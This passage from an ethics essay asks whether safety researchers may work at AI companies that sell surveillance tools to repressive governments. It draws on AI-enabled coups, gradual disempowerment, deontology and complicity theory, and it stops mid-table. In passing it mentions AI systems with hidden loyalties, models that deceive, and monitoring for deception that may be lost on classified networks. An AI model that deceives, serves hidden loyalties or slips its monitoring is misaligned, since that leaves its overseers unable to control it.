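*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions after a single reading of five headlines. A respondent could rate both kinds of danger at ten out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. The experiments didn't measure which bills legislators find time for, whom foundations fund, or what graduate students decide to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented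 harms less visible.

The two concerns might help each other politically. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The concern people express in a survey is weak evidence of what they will do. But if the paper is right, someone who wants AI regulated to prevent human extinction should welcome attention to present harms.

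### Two research communities that seldom meet

Safety and ethics researchers seem to work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified authors by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. By the same keyword count, though, 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both fields.

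Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of that dependence therefore comes from how co-authorship works in AI generally, and very little from the split between safety and ethics.

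Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers and checked 272 of them by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. A paper on hidden backdoors in models counts as disengaged if it never mentions fairness, even if its authors have nothing against fairness research. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's concerns outright. Both fields work on several of the same problems, including faulty benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing.

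None of this shows that one field takes money from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, though they think it may be a main cause of the hostility. Cardiologists and oncologists seldom publish together either, and whether they compete depends on how the health budget is set.

Near-term harms and existential risk compete most clearly for an individual researcher's time. Someone who spends this year on detecting deception in models can't also spend it on wrongful arrests caused by face recognition. That is a reason to choose a research topic carefully, but it doesn't justify contributing to a harm. Working on deception leaves the wrongly arrested no worse off, but building the face recognition system may cause more wrongful arrests.

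### How surveillance and weapons could raise existential risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts took part. It asked them to choose, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the lead is modest and far from a consensus. Both risks could do serious harm within a few years and also make a later existential catastrophe more likely. Centralised power, for example, could lead to a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

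The most direct route is a coup. A ruler has always needed many people to cooperate: soldiers to fire, police to make arrests, officials to run the ministries. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. AI could weaken that check in stages:

1. Surveillance systems read messages, link them to location data and pick out organisers before a strike or protest begins.
2. Autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
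3. AI systems do the work of officials who might resign, leak or delay.
4. Whoever controls these systems can seize power, or keep it after losing an election, with the help of a few people instead of hundreds of thousands.
5. The same systems then protect the regime from the revolts and defections that brought down earlier ones.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this kind of danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry particularly about AI systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest models. Alexander Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) quotes an earlier warning, from a 2018 pledge with more than 5,000 signatories, that lethal autonomous weapons could become instruments of oppression, "especially when linked to surveillance and data systems".

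The fifth step is the weakest. For the loss to be existential, the regime has to last more or less forever and control the whole world. A coup in one country leaves the others free, unless that country has a large enough lead in AI to dominate them or similar coups happen almost everywhere. Someone who expects AI to stay spread among several rival powers should give this route a low probability.

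Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humans could lose control without a coup or any AI system plotting against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise revenue by taxing AI companies instead of wages, and it would no longer need popular goodwill to fill its army, so it would lose less by ignoring the public. Each organisation has reason to replace its people with AI, because those that keep slower and more expensive humans fall behind their competitors.

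If people lost their economic influence, protest would be one of the few ways left to push back, and mass surveillance weakens protest. Surveillance would aggravate the problem more than cause it, since that loss could happen even in a country with excellent privacy laws. The main doubt is whether people who could still vote would let this continue without changing the rules.

Damage could also build up slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual picture of one sudden catastrophe with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, smaller disruptions spread through connected systems and amplify one another, weakening institutions over time until even a small shock is enough to cause a collapse from which society can't recover. In one of her examples, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, it responds with still more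 surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. She expects military AI to produce similar loops between new weapons and rivalry among states.

She illustrates this with an invented world of 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small private laboratories design pathogens with AI, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People who know they may be under surveillance stop speaking freely. Society might survive any one of these problems alone. But a population that can't agree on the facts and doesn't trust its government would respond badly to a crisis such as an engineered pandemic.

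*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had made the related argument that the harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks. It proposed mechanisms and left estimates of likelihood to later work. Kasirzadeh sets aside the question of where the critical thresholds lie. That is a serious gap, because societies also recover, as countries have after wars, famines and decades of secret police. It is much easier to describe everything getting worse at once than to estimate how likely that is.

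Turner raises a separate concern that when a model runs on a classified network, its developer may be unable to use the safety monitoring it relies on to catch deceptive behaviour.

Even a weak link between repression and permanent tyranny could matter a great deal for someone choosing a job. The hypothetical safety job from earlier cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million but makes the worker responsible for a 1 in 10,000 share of a government's repression. If that repression adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny, and such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the worker's share of the added risk is 1 in 100 million, which cancels the job's whole benefit.

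Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives doesn't change this result, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm equally. So even someone who gives full weight to the far future can't ignore a repression that might never end. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, though. If the repression adds only 1 in 10 million, the worker's share cancels a thousandth of the benefit, and the job still looks good on this count.

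### The case for a narrow safety agenda

Many people who worry about extinction think that these routes have little to do with the work AI companies do for governments. A frequent critic of Anthropic, replying to Hubinger's defence of the Palantir partnership, wrote that AI risk basically doesn't come from military technology or intelligence analysis. If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, the danger comes from training ever more capable models, and an analyst using Claude to summarise intercepted messages makes almost no difference to it.

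Other people in that discussion were less sure. One put the chance that alignment is easy enough for ordinary techniques at about 15%, but pointed out that in that case training does influence how powerful models behave, so training them to be lethal would add to the danger. Another thought the net effect was unclear, because certain autonomous weapons would make both coups and loss of control easier, but stronger American security was worth having.

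Security cooperation could lower existential risk in several ways. A company that serves intelligence agencies gets practice at running models on highly secure systems, which it will need to protect a dangerous model from theft. Officials who use AI every day may take warnings about it more seriously. Cooperation could also help keep a democracy from falling behind and losing to a dictatorship with fewer scruples about surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave this last reason in an interview that Turner quotes, saying that nobody could still take for granted that democratic values would win.

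Turner replies that a company can accept all of that and still choose which uses to supply. Helping a democracy defend itself doesn't require giving it the means to profile dissidents. This seems right, although a government may reject such limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

The best reason for a narrow agenda is political, since each new demand brings new opponents. Hubinger had this in mind when he warned against "everything-bagel AI safety". Suppose a bill requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities has 55 votes out of 100, and its sponsors add a ban on police use of face recognition. If five legislators join and twelve leave, the bill has 48 votes and both measures fail. Officials may also stop consulting safety advocates who seem to oppose everything the government does with AI. People who understand deceptive models also often know little about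 policing, which civil liberties groups have worked on for decades.

This is a good argument against campaigning on every issue, but a much weaker one for contributing to the harm. A company that declines to build a system for profiling dissidents may lose revenue and goodwill, but it doesn't have to add a clause to any bill. Safety advocates can leave a problem to civil liberties groups without their employer making it worse.

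Advocates with a narrow agenda also need a way to decide what to leave out. Ignoring biased hiring software to concentrate on extinction is defensible, but ignoring a system that would let a president rule without the army's consent may leave out part of the problem they set out to solve. Bristow and colleagues note that people in both camps already support many of the same policy proposals, so advocates with a narrow agenda can still have allies.

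### Which harms involve a real trade-off

It helps to sort the cases by whether the system reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and by how hard the system would be to undo once in use. These are judgements about particular uses, and a different government or a tighter contract could move a case to another row.

| Near-term harm | Link to existential risk | Does refusing cost long-term safety? |
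|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or lending software | Slight, through lost trust in institutions | Probably, if the revenue pays for useful safety research |
| Harm from foreign intelligence analysis under enforced limits | Weak, but stronger if the limits fail | Possibly, through lost influence and security experience |
| Deaths caused by autonomous weapons that defend a country from attack | Runs both ways: they may deter a dictatorship, or speed up an arms race | Unclear |
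| Profiling a country's whole population for signs of dissent | Strong, because it makes opposition harder to organise | Probably not: refusing also serves long-term safety |
| Armed systems that a leader could use at home without soldiers | Strong, because it removes people who could refuse | Probably not, for the same reason |

Refusing to build a domestic profiling system does little for long-term safety if a competitor supplies an equally good one a week later. The company that refused may also lose its influence over how officials use AI, which brings back the trade-off between near-term harms and existential risk. But delay can help more here than in most markets, because a leader who wants to hold on to power needs the system by a certain date. Although a week will rarely matter, a year's delay could last until after an election.

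## May someone contribute to a grave harm to prevent a much larger one?

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient, including people who agree that five deaths are worse than one. This case, which philosophers call Transplant, is the simplest reason why the permission claim doesn't follow from the priority claim. Someone can think extinction would be far worse than any genocide and still hold that this gives nobody a right to help with a genocide.

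The rule that stops the surgeon is a constraint, which forbids a certain kind of harm even when that harm would produce more good. Philosophers who accept constraints are deontologists. Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they need some other reason to spare the healthy patient.

Constraints forbid a person to commit one wrong even when it would prevent other people from committing several wrongs of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses this as the paradox of deontology. An employee may therefore have to refuse to help one ministry profile dissidents even if helping would stop two other ministries from doing the same. Deontologists can reply that each person is responsible for their own acts. Critics find it self-absorbed to focus on avoiding wrongdoing oneself while the world gets much worse. That criticism has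 some force against someone who turns down safety work mainly to avoid feeling tainted, but less against someone who refuses for the dissidents' sake.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many constraints depend on a difference between doing harm and allowing it. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to a beach to save five people from the tide, but someone who can't move is on the only path that gets there in time. Most people think the driver must stop, because driving on would kill one person, whereas stopping would only fail to save five. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) follow Shelly Kagan in pointing out that this explanation needs a second principle. Driving on would also benefit the five people, so the reason against harming someone must be stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit.

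Suppose an AI company that sells surveillance tools to a repressive government offers a safety researcher a job. Refusing would allow a slightly higher risk of extinction. But if taking the job counts as doing harm to the people under surveillance, the constraint against doing harm favours refusing, even when the expected benefit of taking it is somewhat larger than the harm.

A contribution may not count as doing harm if the harm depends on someone else's choice, such as a government's choice of whom to arrest. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who merely enable a wrong don't cause it in the sense that the constraint against doing harm forbids. Suppose that terrorists will kill a man's family unless he drives them to a place where they can kill a policeman. On this account he may drive them, though he may not shoot the policeman himself. MacAskill and Mogensen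 disagree. They consider an arms trader who knows that a brutal dictator will buy weapons from a less scrupulous competitor if the trader refuses to sell. They think the trader should refuse, and infer that someone can do harm, in the sense that matters, through another person's free choice.

One can accept both verdicts, because the driver saves his family and the trader gains only a sale. Enabling a killing may be easier to justify than killing, but it still requires a good reason. The safety researcher hopes to do much more good than the driver, but she is far less certain of achieving it. Her part in the harm is also smaller. If she studies deception in models, her findings help the government only by making the product more dependable for every customer. A sales engineer who adjusts the system until it reliably identifies strike organisers is much more like the arms trader.

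### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a side track, where it will kill one. They think it is wrong to push a heavy man into its path, even though this would also kill one person and save five. The usual explanation, the doctrine of double effect, is that pushing the man uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. A rough test is whether the plan would still work if the victim escaped. The five would survive if the worker on the side track jumped clear, but they would die if the heavy man stepped aside.

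In *Doing Harm Through Law?*, MacAskill uses this distinction to defend some harmful careers. His example is a corporate lawyer who helps drug companies block cheap generic medicines, and who took the job to earn money for the global poor. She would gladly earn as much in a harmless job, so the harm is a side effect. MacAskill compares her to someone who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. He thinks the benefit must still be much larger than the harm, so it would be wrong to kill 100 civilians in this way to save 101 others.

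The safety researcher usually passes the test of escape. Her findings would be just as valuable if every dissident escaped across the border. She passes less clearly if the surveillance contract pays her salary, because the contract exists only while there are people to watch. The sales engineer does worse, since she is trying to find the organisers, whatever her larger purpose.

Critics say the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it is too easy to manipulate, because almost anyone can name a respectable aim and call everything else a side effect. Some also doubt that foreseeing a harm with certainty differs much from intending it. These are good reasons to look at what a job requires someone to achieve and give little weight to how they describe their motives.

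MacAskill also relies on replaceability. Someone else would take the lawyer's job if she refused it. If she would do less harm than that person, she is like the bystander who diverts the trolley, and she has a reason to take the job even if she donates nothing. An engineer who persuades a ministry to accept tighter limits could make the same argument. But the case of the arms trader suggests that replaceability isn't a complete excuse. The dictator gets his weapons either way, and MacAskill and Mogensen still think the trader should refuse.

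### How much good is enough?

Few philosophers think constraints hold whatever the consequences. Most ethicists would agree to killing one person if it were the only way to save 100,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the view that people may break a constraint to prevent consequences that are bad enough to pass some threshold, as the philosopher Tyler Cook defines it. The threshold can vary with the harm, so that it takes less to justify reading a stranger's messages than torturing him. Any exact figure looks arbitrary, though, because if saving 1,000 people justifies a killing, it is hard to explain why saving 999 doesn't.

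80,000 Hours reports that many people think a harmful act becomes permissible when its benefits are about 100 times the harm. Those with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and those with more deontological views might require over 1,000. It suggests that a much smaller ratio, perhaps 2 to 5 times, could be enough if the harm is only a side effect. 80,000 Hours calls the main figures its "rough impression of the literature". They are for cases where the size of the benefits and harms is certain, and 80,000 Hours advises significantly more caution when it isn't.

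If only people alive today count, the earlier hypothetical safety job saves 8 lives for each death it causes. That ratio is below even the lowest general threshold of 10, but above the 2 to 5 suggested for side effects. On this count, whether the job is permissible depends almost entirely on whether the repression is a side effect of it. If the researcher has overestimated the benefit by a factor of two, the ratio is only 4, which is within the 2 to 5 range, so even the side-effect argument becomes doubtful.

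If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, the ratio is 10 million to 1, which is 10,000 times the strictest figure.

### If every threshold is passed

The same arithmetic can justify an ordinary murder. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what good safety spending achieves, $20 cuts the risk of extinction by 2 in 10 trillion. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that saves 2,000 lives in expectation. Someone who killed a stranger for the $20 in his wallet and gave the money to a good safety project would pass even a threshold of 1,000 to 1.

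Nobody believes that this is permissible, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. The post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* says that killing one person to save billions is permissible because the benefit is so large compared with the harm. That is plausible when someone really can save billions of people. But the threshold for overriding a constraint against harm is meant for rare emergencies. Multiplying a minute change in risk by an enormous number of future lives makes every donation and every day at work count as an emergency, so the constraint no longer restricts anyone.

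The benefit remains very large even after ordinary discounting for how doubtful the estimates are. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to a future with 10¹⁶ lives, and ignores every other future, still gets a ratio of 100,000 to 1. People also can't simply ignore small probabilities. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a modest benefit, with a chance of killing someone that is just small enough to ignore. Anyone who learns that the button might kill a million people instead of one, with the same probability, needs to reconsider pressing it.

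But that case is about small chances of doing harm. One can consistently take those seriously and still deny that a small chance of doing good excuses harming someone. 80,000 Hours proposes a test with this kind of rule, which requires "high-confidence" that the benefits are 100 times the harms. The surgeon in Transplant knows that the organs will save five people. Nobody can be nearly as sure that a particular safety job cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, so hardly any safety job could override a constraint under this rule.

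The rule may seem unfair to large groups, since a thousand researchers might together achieve something that none of them could prove their own job achieves. The fair response is to judge the company's whole programme, and so to count all of the repression too. People who know these companies well still disagree about whether they raise or lower the risk of extinction, so the programme probably doesn't meet the standard either.

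Another response is to limit which benefits people may add together. The most radical version denies that harms to different people add up, because nobody suffers the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this removes the reason to save five workers instead of one, and few deontologists accept it. A more moderate version compares what each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose the repressive government rules 100 million people and the safety job leads to 10 deaths there. The job then raises the average resident's chance of dying in the repression by 1 in 10 million, but lowers their chance of dying from extinction by only 1 in 100 million. The average resident therefore loses ten times as much as anyone gains, and a known dissident loses far more. The residents have a strong complaint even though the job prevents more deaths than it causes.

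Comparing people one at a time seems better than looking only at totals, but it is hard to apply consistently. A vaccine that saves a million people can kill one person with a rare allergy, and under this approach that one death would rule out the vaccine. Some adding up therefore seems unavoidable. Another way to limit it is to refuse to count people who may never exist, but this has the same drawbacks as other person-affecting views.

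Finally, some acts might never be permissible, however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most familiar kind of deontology. It rules out the murder in the $20 example, and it gives an employee grounds to refuse when a manager says that humanity's future depends on compiling a list of people to torture. But an absolute ban on killing would also forbid killing one person to save everyone else alive. Absolute bans also settle few choices of job, because a ban on torture doesn't apply to safety research, and a ban on any chance of contributing to a death would forbid every job.

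An absolute ban works best for a short list of acts, such as choosing victims for a death squad. For the much larger number of jobs that contribute indirectly to harm, demanding good evidence of the benefit is more useful, because it still allows such work in a real emergency.

### The paralysis argument

Taking constraints seriously can itself lead to absurd results once the far future matters. In the paralysis argument, MacAskill and Mogensen contend that ordinary constraints seem to forbid almost any action. The argument goes like this:

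1. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child comes into existence.
2. That child goes on to affect other people, including the timing of later conceptions. Over the centuries the trip leads to many fatal car accidents and prevents many others.
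3. The driver has no reason to expect either more deaths than rescues or more rescues than deaths.
4. If reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to do good, the deaths count for more than the rescues.
5. Someone who stays at home merely allows whatever happens, so everyone should do as little as possible.

They compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for $1. A low total saves a life, and a high total kills someone. A deontologist should refuse to roll, because saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. Yet anyone who goes shopping does much the same thing many times over.

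MacAskill and Mogensen see one promising way for deontologists to escape the paralysis argument, which is to devote their lives to improving the long-term future. The benefits they aim at would then be on the same scale as the harms they can't foresee. On this view, safety research is one of the few permissible jobs, and most other people should stay at home. If the argument works, it is a problem for critics of surveillance contracts, because the constraint they rely on would also rule out their own trips to the shops. But it doesn't show that safety work excuses foreseeable harm to dissidents, since it concerns harms that nobody can foresee, and MacAskill and Mogensen still think the arms trader should refuse.

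In Thornley's summary, deontologists must either accept that these indirect effects matter enormously or find a better objection than the ones the paper considers. Unruh (2020) offers one in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*. In her first case, Ann endangers drivers by putting a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall onto the road. In the second, a rock is already there, and Ann swaps it for another that is just as likely to fall. The new rock may hit a different driver, but Ann has not raised anyone's risk.

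Unruh (2023) argues in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any person living 200 years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh defends the principle that if an act raises nobody's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. People may therefore make the trip, and they have only limited duties to the far future. Surveillance is different because it raises the risk for living people whom the government has already begun to identify.

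The hardest case for this reply is an ambulance whose software makes it run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more people on board. Every resident is safer overall if the town buys it, but buying it still seems wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that an act can violate a constraint even if it leaves everyone better off in expectation. Unruh agrees that the purchase is wrong, and argues that constraints apply to each particular harm, not to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance raises the risk of being run over, even though it lowers the risk of dying from an untreated injury. Similarly, a company that raises the risk of one cancer does harm even if its product lowers the risk of another.

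This would also rule out defending the safety job on the grounds that the dissidents, like everyone else, become less likely to die in an extinction, because a lower risk of extinction doesn't cancel a higher risk of arrest. The weak point is that Unruh needs a principled way to tell one harm from another. If the relevant harm is simply death, the ambulance lowers the risk of it.

Unruh's principle also gives some weight to replaceability. If a competitor would install the same surveillance system on the same day, building it raises nobody's risk and becomes easier to justify. But Unruh points out that someone who shoots a victim whom another gunman was about to shoot can never be sure the victim wouldn't have escaped. The same uncertainty applies to contracts, because if refusing one delays the system by a month, some of the people on the government's list may have time to leave.

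### Why a consequentialist might keep firm rules

Someone who cares only about results might think that none of this applies to them. 80,000 Hours disagrees. Its view is that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if only consequences matter. Many of its reasons are practical:

- **Hidden costs.** A harmful job can damage the reputation of the worker and of any movement they belong to. It can make such jobs more acceptable to people who won't use them to do any good. 80,000 Hours also expects it to weaken character and motivation, which is a prediction that needs evidence.
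- **Overestimated benefits.** People who choose the option with the highest estimated benefit tend to choose one they have overestimated. They are also prone to deceive themselves, especially when they stand to gain money, status or influence. 80,000 Hours adds that people who broke rules for the greater good have a terrible record, and include many of the worst people in history.
- **Moral uncertainty.** In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. A consequentialist should allow for some chance of being wrong, and will find it easier to cooperate with everyone else by avoiding acts that they consider wicked.
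- **Better alternatives.** There is often a harmless job nearby that does almost as much good.

These reasons still matter to someone who counts every future life, because counting those lives makes the hidden harms larger too. If a researcher's example puts one equally able person off safety work, the job has probably achieved nothing, however many future lives are at stake. Overestimating the good one's work does is a particular problem in AI safety because a researcher, unlike a surgeon, may never find out whether the work lowered the risk.

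The argument from moral uncertainty is the least secure of the four. If people weigh moral theories by how much is at stake under each, even a small credence in a theory that counts all future lives can outweigh everything else, and the original problem returns. The argument works better as plain caution. Someone who isn't sure which theory is right should take a harmless option when it is nearly as good. The availability of alternatives is therefore probably the most important consideration for someone choosing between jobs, and it is also the easiest to check.

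These reasons support a strong presumption against taking a harmful job, but none of them rules out every such job. A consequentialist can set the presumption aside in an exceptional enough case.

### One job, step by step

80,000 Hours turns its advice into a test, and illustrates it with someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. The donation does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. A rough estimate of the harm is about $70,000 a year, so the benefits are over 50 times the harm. Even that ratio isn't clearly enough, and the test also takes into account the kind of harm. 80,000 Hours considers a hedge fund acceptable if it takes money from wealthy investors who understand the risks, but not a lender that hides the risks of a mortgage.

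For the safety researcher at the company that sells surveillance tools, the test goes as follows:

1. *Are the total benefits larger than the harms, including hidden ones?* Counting only people alive today, the job saves 80 lives and costs 10. It passes unless the hidden costs are equivalent to more than 70 lives, or the researcher is barely more confident than not that the job lowers the risk of extinction.
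2. *Is it highly certain that the benefits are 100 times larger, or 10 to 1,000 times on other moral views?* No. The ratio is 8 to 1, and the much higher ratios depend on guesses about the far future.
3. *Is the harm a means to the good end? Do the victims not consent? Does the arrangement exploit anyone, or is it unjust?* The harm is probably a side effect, but the dissidents haven't consented to it and the repression is plainly unjust.

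If the answer to any question in the third step is yes, 80,000 Hours says it is probably best not to take the job, though this depends on the situation. Read strictly, this step conflicts with its own view that 2 to 5 times as much benefit as harm may be enough when the harm is a side effect. Civilians near an ammunition factory don't consent to the bombing either, and 80,000 Hours accepts that tolerating civilian casualties in a just war can be justified. So the lack of consent should count heavily against the researcher's job but not rule it out. If she is right about the benefit and can't do nearly as much good elsewhere, she has a respectable case for taking it. The sales engineer doesn't, because her larger share of the repression could cancel the whole benefit, in which case her job fails at the first step.

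80,000 Hours is more open to national security work than this might suggest. It thinks the American security establishment has a big effect on how AI develops, and that enough progress in reducing the risks could outweigh serious harm. But it lists weapons development among the jobs whose harms are probably too great, though it warns that it hasn't researched the list thoroughly.

Its example of a justified exception is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for German soldiers in his factories and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to all harmful careers has to explain why Schindler acted well. Schindler deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, so the German army got less from him than it would have from another manager. MacAskill argues that Schindler should have stayed even if he could have escaped and saved far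 fewer people.

Schindler knew who would die if he left, and he could see whether his plan was working. He also reduced the harm that his own factories did. A safety researcher who improves a model for every customer can't say the same, and may never know whether anyone is alive because of her work. Schindler's case is much closer to that of an engineer who stays at a surveillance company because she can get particular people's names removed from a list.

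## When does an AI worker share responsibility for what customers do?

If a government uses an AI company's model to find and jail dissidents, the officials commit the wrong. A safety researcher at the company is at most complicit, which means that she shares responsibility for their wrong because she knowingly contributed to it. She is probably much less complicit than a colleague who installs the system for the secret police. But the excuses people in both jobs make (someone else would do it, my part is tiny, I couldn't have known) usually reduce the blame without removing it.

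### Joining a project or making a difference

Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that when a large group does something terrible, every member may truthfully say that they made no difference and had no control, which would leave nobody accountable.

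Kutz, a philosopher of law, therefore rejects both assumptions. His alternative, the Complicity Principle, holds people accountable for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Participating means intending to do one's part in something that a group does together. If one friend brings the wine and another brings the cheese, both can say "we had a picnic". Likewise, Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds each member of the aircrews that firebombed Dresden in 1945 accountable for the whole raid, even though one bomber fewer would hardly have changed the firestorm. He calls participation a threshold condition, which leaves open how harshly to judge each person who meets it.

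Two of Kutz's examples are close to jobs in AI. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it puts some of them in land mines. Kutz counts him as a participant because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. In the other, a pacifist named Miriam works in a university laboratory on technology that is funded by the Defense Department and likely to end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

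Other philosophers think that complicity requires an actual contribution. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) argues that a person must perform a contributing action to be an accomplice. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that an accomplice must at least voluntarily do something they know contributes to another's wrong, but need not want the wrong to happen. In a later summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin add that a potential contribution can be enough. They also distinguish complicity from committing a wrong jointly, which makes everyone involved fully responsible.

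Each approach can assign responsibility where the other may not. Suppose a company assigns an engineer to its police contract and later throws away everything he wrote. Kutz would hold him accountable because he took part in the project, even though he contributed little or nothing. Suppose instead that an independent academic publishes a method for linking anonymous accounts, knowing that a dictator's police will use it. Lepora and Goodin would consider her complicit because she contributes to the repression, but Kutz probably would not, because she hasn't joined any project with the police.

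Kutz gives the better explanation of why people in large groups can't all excuse themselves. But his principle spreads accountability so widely that it could include the cook in an AI company's canteen, who also does her part in a shared enterprise and may have read about the police contract. A theory that distinguishes between the cook and the sales engineer is more useful to someone comparing jobs.

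Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between "I only work in the lab" and what the lab does. She asks instead whether people's descriptions of their own jobs make sense, given the aims and rules of the institution they work for. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He could see himself as a defender of justice, but he was enforcing the internal rules of an organisation that was carrying out mass murder.

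Pauer-Studer's question is a good one for safety staff, though no AI company is remotely like the SS. "I make models safer" is a coherent job description at a company where a bad test result can stop a sale, but it becomes less coherent if the safety team mainly exists to get models approved for whoever is paying.

### How complicit, and the Rwandan camps

Lepora and Goodin treat blame for complicity as depending on four factors:

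- **Badness:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew about the wrong and knew that they were contributing to it.
- **Contribution:** how much the helper's act adds to the wrong. An act counts for more if the wrongdoer couldn't have managed without it, if it is close to the wrong, or if nobody can reverse it.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

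The notes *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* also count a role in the planning as part of a helper's contribution. According to the notes, helpers can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. For example, a locksmith who opens a door for a burglar may want only his fee.

Lepora and Goodin's best-known example comes from humanitarian aid, where Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, huge numbers of refugees fled to camps, most of them across the border, and so did the perpetrators. *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) describes how the perpetrators ran the camps and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies that fed the camps were also feeding the killers and helping them keep control. The French section of MSF pulled out in late 1994, while other sections stayed into 1995.

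The agencies' complicity was serious by the four factors. The wrong was about as bad as any, and after the first months they almost certainly knew about it. Their food and medicine were close to essential, because the camp leaders couldn't have held on to so many people without them. Only the last factor clearly favoured the agencies, because they shared none of the killers' aims.

An agency could still have been right to stay. Lepora and Goodin say that complicity is sometimes the right choice on balance, so showing that someone is complicit doesn't show that they should stop. In July 1994, when cholera was killing thousands of refugees, leaving would have been very hard to defend. By November the epidemic was over and the leaders clearly controlled the camps, so an agency could reasonably have changed its mind. Its purpose hadn't changed, but it was doing less good and knew more about the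 harm.

A doctor in the camps, like Schindler in his factories, could see whether the work was helping. The camp leaders were exploiting the doctor's own patients, so the same people received the benefit and suffered the harm. A safety researcher who compares herself to the agencies that stayed can't claim either advantage.

### Scoring the five jobs

Suppose an AI company sells its model to a government, which uses it to find and jail dissidents, and newspapers have reported this. How serious the wrong is doesn't depend on which contributor is being scored, so the table leaves out the first factor and scores the others from 0 to 3.

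| Job | Knowledge | Contribution | Shared purpose | Knowledge × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the company | 2: has read the reports | 1: makes the model more dependable for every customer | 0 | 2 |
| Product engineer | 2: has read the reports | 2: improves the abilities that the government uses | 0 | 4 |
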